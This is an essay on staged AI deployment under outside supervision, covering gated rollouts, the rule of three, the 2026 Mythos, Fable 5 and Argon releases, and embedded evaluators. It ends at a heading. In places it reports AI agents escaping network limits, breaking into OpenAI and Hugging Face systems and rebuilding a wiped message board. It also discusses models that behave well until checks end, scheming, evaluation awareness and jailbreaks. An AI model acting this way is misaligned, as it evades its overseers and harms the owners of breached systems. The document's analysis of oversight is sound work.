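# Staged deployment of AI systems under outside supervision, with escalating intervention when safety targets are missed

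## What the arrangement is and the argument for it

Staged deployment under outside supervision introduces an AI system in steps, starting with few users, few places or narrow powers. A body outside the company that built the system monitors its performance against a safety target and asks for a correction when it falls short. A system that meets the target gets more users or wider powers, while one that keeps missing it faces stronger measures, up to withdrawal.

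Regulators already use versions of this arrangement for driverless cars, medicines and banks. The most advanced AI came closer to it in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of his own employees and pointed to bank supervision as a model. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) welcomed the promise but objected that it leaves out what makes bank supervision work: the bank does not control the supervisor's pay, everyone knows which supervisory step comes next, and the supervisor can ultimately give orders.

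The arrangement is a loop of limited release, outside observation, comparison with a target, correction, and then either wider release or a stronger intervention. Engineers would recognise this as feedback control. The most important condition, which Rosenbacke and colleagues take from that field, is that information must arrive while an intervention can still change the result. If a company widens access in steps but nobody compares the results with anything, the steps only slow the rollout.

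### An invented example

Suppose a company builds an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human help, to pay invoices. The agent is deployed in stages, each with stated limits on what it may do. In the first stage, 20 organisations may use it for payments of up to €1,000. An outside overseer receives the payment logs directly. The safety target is at most one unauthorised payment in 10,000. The agent must meet this target for three months to move to the next stage, a condition called the gate. It makes 40,000 payments in that time, three of them unauthorised, so it passes the gate.

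The second stage admits 200 organisations, still with the €1,000 limit. Fraudsters now have enough to gain from studying the agent, and they learn that it often accepts a forged letter about a supplier's new bank account. Over three months, 100 of 400,000 payments go to the wrong account, or 2.5 in 10,000. This rate misses the target, and the miss is a trigger, an observation that starts a stronger intervention. The overseer demands an explanation, and the company commits in writing to add a check on changed bank details within six weeks. A commitment to fix a named fault by a set date is called a corrective plan.

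The company meets the deadline, but the check catches only crude forgeries, and there are 80 wrong payments among another 400,000 over the next three months. After this second miss, the overseer moves up its escalation ladder, the ordered list of interventions that runs from a question to withdrawal. It orders a rollback, which limits the agent to the original 20 organisations. It also sets restoration criteria, the conditions for lifting the restriction. The agent must pass a test with forged letters that the company has not seen and meet its target for three more months.

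The two misses cost at most €180,000. If the company had sold the agent to 20,000 organisations at once, the same fault would have produced about 10,000 wrong payments in the first three months, before anyone had the figures. The example favours the arrangement, though, because the logs were accurate, the target measured the right thing, each loss was small and the order took effect.

### The AI terms

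Most of the current debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An agent is usually such a model with tools attached. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment, before or after release, of a model's performance, capabilities, weaknesses or likely effects. It defines a safeguard as a measure meant to keep a system from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon.

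A developer can keep a model on its own servers and let customers use it over the internet, which allows the developer to monitor use, change the model or cut someone off. It can instead publish the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model answers. Anyone can then run a copy, and nobody can recall the copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore treats the choice of release channel as a way of reducing risk in itself.

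### Other ways of regulating the same system

Staged supervision most closely resembles approval before sale, but it spreads the decision over several dates. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes such an approval scheme, in which regulators could eventually use independent tests to decide whether a risky frontier model may go on the market, and could first demand more tests, more safeguards or further training. If approval happens only once, the regulator makes its strongest decision when it knows least about how people will use the product, and it has no planned occasion to reconsider.

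A developer can also widen access gradually without outside supervision. OpenAI calls its version iterative deployment, and its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety as a science based on learning from real releases. This can work: OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that existing evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access.

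That is nearly the full loop, but OpenAI filled every role, including reading the evidence and deciding when the repair was good enough. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research there, had already argued that the company's account of its approach leaned towards releasing models unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Well-known academic proposals for gradual and gated release also lack an outside supervisor. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes them as decisions that a developer makes about its own interface.

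This arrangement differs from human review of single decisions, in which a "human in the loop", such as a clerk, approves each payment before it leaves. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) classes such review as control, which acts on a system before or while it operates, and reserves the word oversight for policy, governance and checks after the fact. It warns that the human in the loop can end up approving decisions as a formality, and that some systems run too fast for anyone to step in. The overseer in the invented example reads the record of 400,000 payments, rather than approving each one, and decides whether the agent may keep making them. Manheim and Homewood insist that all oversight meant to prevent harm depends on control, and this overseer's does too, because somebody has to be able to switch the agent off.

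Liability makes those responsible for harm pay afterwards, but it requires an injured party and a traceable cause. Bengio and colleagues think it uncertain whether existing law can establish that cause for AI. Harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, and responsibility is spread over developers, application builders, deployers and users. An overseer can act after a near miss, when nobody has been injured and so nobody can sue. A country can have both liability and outside supervision.

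*Technology Speed Limits*, a 2026 paper by the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo, formally models why a limit that moves with the evidence might do better than a general pause, which halts everyone whatever the evidence about a particular system. In the model, people learn about a technology by scaling it up, which risks irreversible harm, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. At each date the regulator limits the technology's scale to the level it would choose if it controlled the technology directly, given everything it has learned so far. The company pays nothing at or below the limit and an infinite penalty above it.

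Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other scheme of charges has a better worst case for society when the regulator does not know how much more the company has learned or, within limits, how far the company's interests differ from society's. Roughly, a company that gains more than society when things go well, or suffers less when they go badly, will stay below the ceiling only for reasons that are also good for society. If the technology has finitely many levels, this is also the only scheme with an equally good worst case that the regulator will have no reason to change partway through. A pause is the special case in which the ceiling does not move.

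The result supports deploying in stages. It gives little guidance on how to respond to a failure, because the model rules out rollback by never allowing scale to decrease, and its infinite penalty assumes an enforcer who never hesitates.

### The argument in five premises

The argument for staged deployment predates frontier AI. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society and lists 16 conditions for conducting one responsibly. They include monitoring, a willingness to adapt or stop, containment of risks, deliberate scaling up, and harm that is reversible or at least compensated. He draws on David Collingridge's control dilemma, which holds that nobody knows a technology's effects while it is new and easy to change, and that it has become hard to change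 by the time people know them. Deploying in small, monitored steps is supposed to reveal the effects while the technology is still easy to change.

For AI the argument needs five premises:

1. Some dangers show only in use.
2. Harm in the early stages is small and reversible.
3. The overseer sees the warning in time.
4. The overseer then acts.
5. The action changes the outcome.

The first two are reasons to start small. The other three must hold together, or starting small only postpones the harm. Even if each of the three steps is fairly reliable, the whole arrangement can be unreliable. Suppose, for illustration, that an overseer has an 80 per cent chance of seeing a given warning in time, then an 80 per cent chance of acting on it, and that the action has an 80 per cent chance of working. The arrangement would then stop about half of the dangers (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

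**Some dangers show only in use.** Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between a model's test results and its behaviour in the world. They cite a study of language models trained to sound warm. The training made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same as more reliable models on standard tests. This result could support better tests as much as monitoring of real use. They also cite a more directly relevant medical study, in which models with strong test scores gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

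*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives reasons to doubt that testing will ever catch every danger. Malicious users invent new misuses, models interact with other systems in unexpected ways, and people make a released model more capable by connecting it to new tools. This premise would be false if evaluations became good enough to find all such dangers before release. The argument would also be weaker if a danger stayed hidden during limited use as well. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a deceptive model that behaves well until it has passed the checks. John Wentworth generalizes this worry in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, arguing that people can probably fix the problems they can see and work on, so the fatal ones are likely to be those that escape this process.

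The argument assumes that **harm in the early stages is small and reversible**. This is most plausible when damage grows with the number of users, as it did with the invoices. It would be false for a system that can do great damage with one user or none. From May to July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents got around the limits on their network access while the company was training them and testing their hacking skills internally. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount the incident from a brief by a UN-mandated scientific panel and add that no human directed the individual steps. A first stage that began with the first customer would have come too late to prevent this incident, which occurred during internal use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*,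 point out that outsiders know far less about how developers decide on internal use than about public releases.

A deployment can also become hard to reverse in less obvious ways. An organisation that has dismissed its accounts staff cannot easily go back to paying invoices by hand, even if the agent has served only 20 customers.

The argument assumes that **the overseer sees the warning in time**. This would be false if the evidence stayed inside the company, or if it reached the overseer but nobody there understood it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) observe in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside evaluators have mostly tested models before release and through external interfaces, while the risks also depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. Even OpenAI's engineers, who had full access to their own systems, noticed some of the agents' unauthorised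 traffic in May 2026 but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues rightly decline to draw a general rule from one two-month delay, but an overseer that depended on quarterly reports could easily have been slower.

**The overseer then acts.** An overseer may have both the power and the grounds to act but choose to wait, which supervisors call forbearance. The Swiss financial supervisor, FINMA, had voiced concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The case shows that the premise can fail, but not how often, because there is no collapse to study when waiting turns out well. With frontier AI, the premise could fail simply because the overseer has no power to use. In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues found no leading laboratory that had described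 who outside the company could stop anything.

The argument for the arrangement assumes that intervening changes the outcome. O'Brien and colleagues list what a developer can do once a deployed model proves dangerous: block certain users, limit how often people can use it, remove features, forbid certain uses or shut it down. These measures all require the developer to still control access. Even then, a correction can miss the cause. During the 2026 incident, OpenAI rebuilt the service its agents had been using and wiped the message board they used to communicate. Within days of the evaluations restarting, the agents had built a new message board.

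An order can also be less effective when customers depend on the system. In a scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, the developer restricts access for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, because cutting those customers off would itself cause harm. And if a company obeys in full while a competitor sells much the same capability, the order shifts the danger to the competitor's system without reducing it.

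## Stages: what a limited release can and cannot show

The invented payment agent had two limits, one on how many organisations could use it and one on the size of a payment. Real systems have more limits that a developer or an overseer can loosen step by step. Who can use a system often matters more than how many can. A developer can start with security specialists or paying subscribers, or accept only customers a government has approved, as OpenAI did at first with GPT-5.6. It can also limit the tasks, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, which it opened to everyone in June 2026 but which hands most questions about hacking and biology to a weaker model.

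Limits on tools determine what a system can access, such as the web, a company's code or its bank account. Limits on autonomy determine how much it can do before a person has to approve the next step. Limits on territory matter most for machines that move. Driverless-car permits, for example, can restrict where the cars may drive. The earliest stage is use inside the company that built the system, before customers can use it.

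A developer that loosens several limits on the same day will find it hard to tell which change caused a new fault.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that generated text. The company feared that people would use the full version, with 1.5 billion weights, to mass-produce deceptive writing, so in February it published only a small one. Larger versions followed in May and August. The full model came out in November, when OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent computer science graduates had published their own replica. Anyone could download each version OpenAI released, so the stages limited the size of the model but not who could use it.

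The staged releases of 2026 took the opposite approach, giving a small group access to a powerful model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but kept it from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to organisations that would use the model for defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, and mentions over 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June the company added about 150 more, bringing the total to roughly 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new organisations came from more than 15 countries and industries such as power, water and health care, and each had to meet security requirements before getting access.

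Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, and it flagged about 6,200 flaws as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, most of them from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these. They judged 91 per cent to be real and 62 per cent to be as serious as the model had estimated.

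Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Several maintainers asked the company to slow down. A laboratory test of whether a model can find flaws could hardly have shown that volunteers would receive more reports than they could handle. This is good evidence for the first premise, that some dangers appear only in use.

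The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the small number of patches suspicious and objected that outsiders had to take the company's word for its data. Anthropic said the number was low because the usual 90-day period for repairs had barely begun, some patches appear without notice, and maintainers were overloaded. The company also has a good reason to keep quiet about flaws that attackers could still use, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of tasks the model had carried out or the number that had gone wrong. Its two progress reports gave neither figure, so nobody outside the company could quantify the model's safety.

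The move to the next stage was just as hard to check. Anthropic had promised a general release once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably, but its announcements gave no numerical threshold for this condition. On 2 June it wrote that it had yet to develop such safeguards and knew of no other company that had. On 9 June it declared its safeguards robust enough and released Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that a public version came less than three months after the release to a handful of trusted organisations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, quotes the company's head of product management attributing the timing to greater confidence in the safeguards. Nolan also notes that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing just over a week earlier. The order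 of events doesn't prove a commercial motive, but an outsider could not tell from it whether the safeguards had met the original condition or the company had relaxed that condition.

Google moved faster still, releasing its new frontier model 13 days after announcing it. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September, and Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* adds that only paying subscribers could use it in the app at first. Before the release, only vetted security experts and the US government had access, and Google gave the government that access voluntarily. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the terms for such partners: Google checks each organisation's background, only internal security teams may use the models, the organisation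 must track which employees use them, and nobody may share or resell access.

Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reported Google's statement that early testers had used Argon to find a flaw in hospital software that exposed personal information and that other advanced models had missed. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes a finding from Google's own safety report that, without safeguards, the model might be approaching thresholds for serious help with cyberattacks, for dangerous biological information and for evading human oversight. A thirteen-day release to a group of trusted experts can't reveal much about these dangers.

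### The rule of three

Suppose a stage passes with no harm at all. A short calculation gives the most that anyone can conclude from this. Let *p* be the chance that a single task causes harm, and assume that this chance is the same for every task and that the tasks are independent of one another. The chance that *n* tasks in a row cause no harm is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high harm rate would make such a clean record very unlikely, so the record rules high rates out. By convention, the highest rate it leaves standing is the one at which a clean record would have had a 5 per cent chance:

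(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes *n* tasks without harm, the 95 per cent upper bound on its harm rate is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After a trial of 100,000 tasks without harm, the rate could still be as high as 3 harms in every 100,000 tasks. At a billion tasks a day, that rate would mean 30,000 harms a day.

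| Clean tasks in the trial | Highest harm rate left standing | Harms per day at that rate, with a billion tasks a day | Chance that a one-in-a-million fault appears in a trial of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 | 9.5% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 | 95% |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 | almost 100% |

The bound is only an upper limit, and the true rate may well be zero. Small trials are good at finding common faults. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 tasks, for example, has a 95 per cent chance of appearing within the first 3,000. The problem is faults so rare that a trial will probably miss them, but so harmful that they still matter at full scale.

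The rule also helps in deciding how much to expand at each stage. If a stage with no observed harms is followed by one with ten times as many tasks, the expected number of harms in the new stage is at most about 30, whatever the size of the first. Going from 100,000 tasks to a billion is a ten-thousandfold increase, which raises that ceiling to about 30,000. Moderate increases therefore limit how far the possible damage of each stage can exceed what the previous stage has shown, provided that someone is counting the harms and can stop the release.

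The payment agent passed its first gate with three unauthorised payments in 40,000, below the target of one in 10,000. But the same method, extended to a record with three harms, puts the upper bound on the rate at about 1.9 in 10,000, nearly twice the target. If the gate had required 95 per cent confidence that the agent met its target, the agent would have failed with even one unauthorised payment.

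Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND did this calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring their death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles.

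Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so just under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. An early decision about driverless cars has to rest on these more common events and on the assumption that whatever prevents injuries also prevents deaths. An overseer of AI agents could count near misses in the same way, but would need a reason to think that near misses and disasters have the same causes.

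### Where the formula fails

The rule of three assumes that the tasks in the next stage will resemble those in the last, but the design of a staged AI release tends to change the tasks from one stage to the next.

The developer chooses the early users. A clean record at Project Glasswing would show that security teams at large companies do not use Mythos Preview to commit crimes, which few people had feared, but not what criminals would do with the model. People the developer did not choose may also get access. Fortune (2026) reported that an unauthorised group had been using Mythos Preview during the limited release.

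A developer can hire people to play the attackers. Before it released Fable 5, Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could find a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards on almost any request. They found none in over 1,000 hours. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one success in every 333 hours, even if real attackers are no better than the hired ones. A thousand people trying at once would put in 333 hours in 20 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial round of testing. Anthropic aimed to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale, and didn't claim to have made them impossible. It now keeps 30 days of traffic partly to help catch them. The case for the general release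 therefore rested on continued monitoring as well as on the earlier tests.

Real attackers also learn. The payment agent's error rate in its second stage was 2.5 in 10,000, above even the cautious upper bound calculated from the first stage. That bound was correct for the first stage, but by the second, trying to defraud the agent had become worth the effort.

Correlated faults reduce how much a limited release can show. Suppose that 50 organisations run 2,000 tasks each, for a total of 100,000. If a fault depends on how an organisation has set up its software, the trial contains only 50 independent observations. Even if none of the 50 shows the fault, the rule of three allows for it in up to about 6 per cent of all organisations. Correlation also makes harms arrive together. Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so a trick that works on one customer's copy may work on everybody's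 the same afternoon. The average harm rate could be identical to that of a system with scattered faults, but the overseer would not see small failures first as a warning.

Finally, the model may change between stages. The first partners tested Mythos Preview, which was never released to the public. Fable 5 uses a successor model with a new set of safeguards, and Anthropic released both to the general public on the same day. Much of what the company had learned probably still applied, since the models were related, but strictly the count of clean tasks, *n*, returns to zero with every new version. A company that updates its models every few weeks would never build up a large count. An overseer therefore needs a rule for how much of the old evidence still applies. For example, a small update might keep the earlier record, while a new model or a new safeguard would have to spend some time in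 a limited stage again.

An advantage of limited release over testing is that real customers and their work give a model fewer clues that it is being evaluated. According to thezvi, Argon recognises evaluations much more often than its predecessor did, though the evidence is mixed on how much this affects its behaviour. Even in a limited release, though, the deceptive model that O'Brien and colleagues describe could wait for the restrictions to end.

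### Published weights and models that never leave the company

The second premise, that early harm is small and reversible, fails most clearly when a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. The developer can prepare in stages, by publishing a smaller version first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or by running the model on its own servers for some months and watching how people use it, but publication itself happens all at once. An overseer then loses every intervention that depends on the developer's control of the model. Users can retrain the model to answer requests that it used to refuse. They can also run it without safeguards like those of Fable 5, which are separate AI systems that check a model's inputs and outputs.

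The first premise holds for published weights, perhaps more than for anything else, because thousands of people will modify the model in ways that no tester has tried. Their discoveries can improve the next model but not this one, because publication is irreversible. The decision to publish therefore has to rest on all the evidence that a hosted model could supply over several gates. GPT-2's release was just as irreversible, but it did little known harm in 2019 because the model was weak.

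Openness has benefits, such as letting independent researchers study a model without asking permission. These benefits are a reason to publish some models, but publication can't be reversed.

Keeping the weights private doesn't fully remove the problem, because a competitor can train its own model on a hosted model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic screens Fable 5's traffic for distillation and says one reason is that the resulting copies could lack safeguards.

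Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to its developer. They expect the most advanced systems to be used internally first, and some never to be released, because a company that can automate its own AI research has a strong reason to keep that ability to itself. Such a system may also have fewer safeguards and more permissions than those sold to customers. If Stix and colleagues are right, an overseer could learn very little about a company's most dangerous system from a careful public rollout.

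The events of 2026 support them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in at Hugging Face mainly to a research model that only OpenAI was using. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real-world systems during testing before release. The rule of three is not much help here because it puts an upper bound on the rate of harm without measuring how bad a single instance can be.

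Stages could begin earlier, with the first use inside the company. Stix and colleagues recommend that developers test for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend, before using a system internally, and grant employees access in tiers according to need. They also want companies to set up a board and team to supervise internal use, and to share key information with government agencies. Because the board and team would be part of the company, the government would still depend on what the company chose to share. Legislation may give the government authority over internal use. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most cases the word "deploy" could be read to cover more than a public or commercial release.

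An internal stage also needs limits that hold, and OpenAI's network restrictions failed. The limits of any stage are safeguards, and someone has to test them like any others.

### Who gets the head start

A limited release also puts those it leaves out at a disadvantage. Attackers do not wait to be given access, while every defender without it has to use weaker tools. In June, when its programme had about 200 members, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. The general release did not close this gap, because Fable 5 routes cybersecurity questions to the weaker model. Security teams can apply to have some safeguards lifted, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest version of the less restricted model is still available only to vetted organisations.

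The lists of early users also favour large firms. Some of the world's richest companies were among the first to use Mythos Preview, and they received a share of up to $100 million in usage credits. Google tells applicants for its programme to contact their Google Cloud account team, which is easiest for existing customers. Early access also lets large firms learn to work with a new generation of models before their smaller competitors can.

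Anthropic replies that defenders need a head start, and that this benefits far more people than those given access. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. Everyone who updates Firefox benefits, whether or not they have access to the model. Anthropic estimates that, for most of the organisations that joined Project Glasswing in June, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. If only a few hundred organisations can have the model at first, it makes sense to choose those whose software many others rely on.

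This argument is good for Firefox but weaker for a regional hospital that runs software no partner maintains. It also depends on how fast people can repair the flaws the model finds. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. By late May, 75 of 530 reported flaws had been patched, so much of the head start could run out before the repairs are done.

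Anthropic also could not simply have given the model to all defenders at once, because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the person asking wants to repair it or exploit it. Somebody has to check who is asking, which takes time. The fairer complaint is that the company selling the model decides who counts as a defender and how long everyone else must wait. Google has announced that it will admit hundreds of new partners to its programme, according to The News' *Google's flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*, but Google will still choose them. An outside body could set the admission criteria and reserve places for small organisations, without giving the model to anyone it had not vetted.

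## The overseer: access, independence and authority

In the invented payment agent example, the overseer received the logs directly and could order a rollback that the company had to carry out. Few outsiders who check real AI systems have either direct access to logs or the power to give binding orders. Oversight can mean anything from reading a company's safety report to closing a bank, so it helps to consider access, independence and authority separately. Access is what the outsider can examine, such as the finished model, the company's records or its staff. Independence depends on who chose the outsider, who pays it and who can dismiss it. Authority is what the outsider can order when it finds a fault.

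An overseer needs access to notice a warning and authority to act on it. It needs independence for both, because an evaluator that fears losing its position may look less hard and report more gently. Overseers often have some of these properties but not others. A company's own safety engineer may see everything but can be fired for objecting. A judge can order almost anything but sees only the evidence the parties bring.

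### Testing from outside

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute are government bodies that test frontier models. Taxpayers fund both, and no developer can dismiss their staff, but they have largely relied on developers to give them models. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI named both among its outside testers. It had given assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates.

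Such testing can lead to repairs even though the testers have no power to order them. In 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over a user's session, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. A company has good reason to make a quick, cheap repair, but neither institute's testers can make it hold back a profitable model if the repair would take six months.

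Private evaluators do similar work. METR, a nonprofit, measures what AI agents can do and how they might escape control, and Apollo Research specialises in testing models for scheming. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. METR says it has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It says these companies have also given it access to models and tokens, the units in which they charge for model use.

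Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns, as Charnock and colleagues do, that testing a model shortly before release misses much of the danger. Such tests cannot show, for example, whether the company's monitors cover every internal use or how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo was working towards becoming an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face incident supports that conclusion.

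Evaluators had begun to gain more access earlier in 2026. In May, METR published a review of one section of a risk report that Anthropic had written about its own models. Such a review starts from the company's account of the danger. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI allowed more access to private information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents keep running without permission, but could not make them hard to shut down. The break-in at Hugging Face followed within months. METR had not predicted that incident, but it had described a closely related danger, and its report did not oblige anyone to act.

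A company can also hire an auditor, and the companies that signed a White House accord in 2026 pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. An auditor may see a great deal, but the company it audits chooses and pays it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen millions of dollars, that Andersen approved Enron's accounts, and that both firms collapsed.

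### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's September 2026 promise was meant to solve the problem of access. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access like an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's essay that lists the evaluators' tasks as verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and helping assess how it trains models as well as the finished products.

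Anthropic began to carry out the promise on 15 October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, from the French technology site Clubic, adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for competitors, but it will consider sharing it when the stakes are high enough.

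Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less access and independence. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

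METR's first report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November and examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. But according to the report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had described three weeks earlier. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. METR also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert might have drawn other conclusions from it.

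METR told readers what kinds of evidence were missing, as far as it could without revealing the evidence itself, which is better than leaving the gaps undisclosed. Still, embedding expanded what METR could see more than what others could check.

OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments are narrower than Altman's promise suggested:

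- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months. They are examining whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful answers or actions.
- The research lab Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
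- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and chooses which employees Apollo may interview. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says that if any other employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

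*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and if it refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The paper calls this freedom to describe the limits of Apollo's own work essential to the agreement. OpenAI says that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

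Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to set it up, but he thinks it breaks Altman's promise of employee-like access. Going by the published terms, he is right. The restriction on conversations may matter most, since an engineer who notices that a monitor keeps failing is unlikely to ask management for permission to mention it.

The table compares these arrangements with the bank supervision that Amodei offered as a model.

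| Overseer | Access | Independence | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and the UK institute | Mostly models that developers agree to share | Public money; developers cannot dismiss the staff | Nothing |
| Private evaluators testing before release | Whatever the developer grants for the test | Often free tokens from developers, which can decline the next test | Nothing |
| Auditors hired by the company | Whatever the contract allows | The client chooses and pays them | Nothing |
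| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems that the risk team uses | No cash from AI companies; Anthropic chose METR | Nothing |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Selected models, records and staff | OpenAI chose them and agreed different terms with each | Nothing |
| Bank supervisors | The bank's records and staff | The state or a levy pays them; the bank cannot dismiss them | Corrections, up to the loss of the licence |

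### Can six people check Anthropic?

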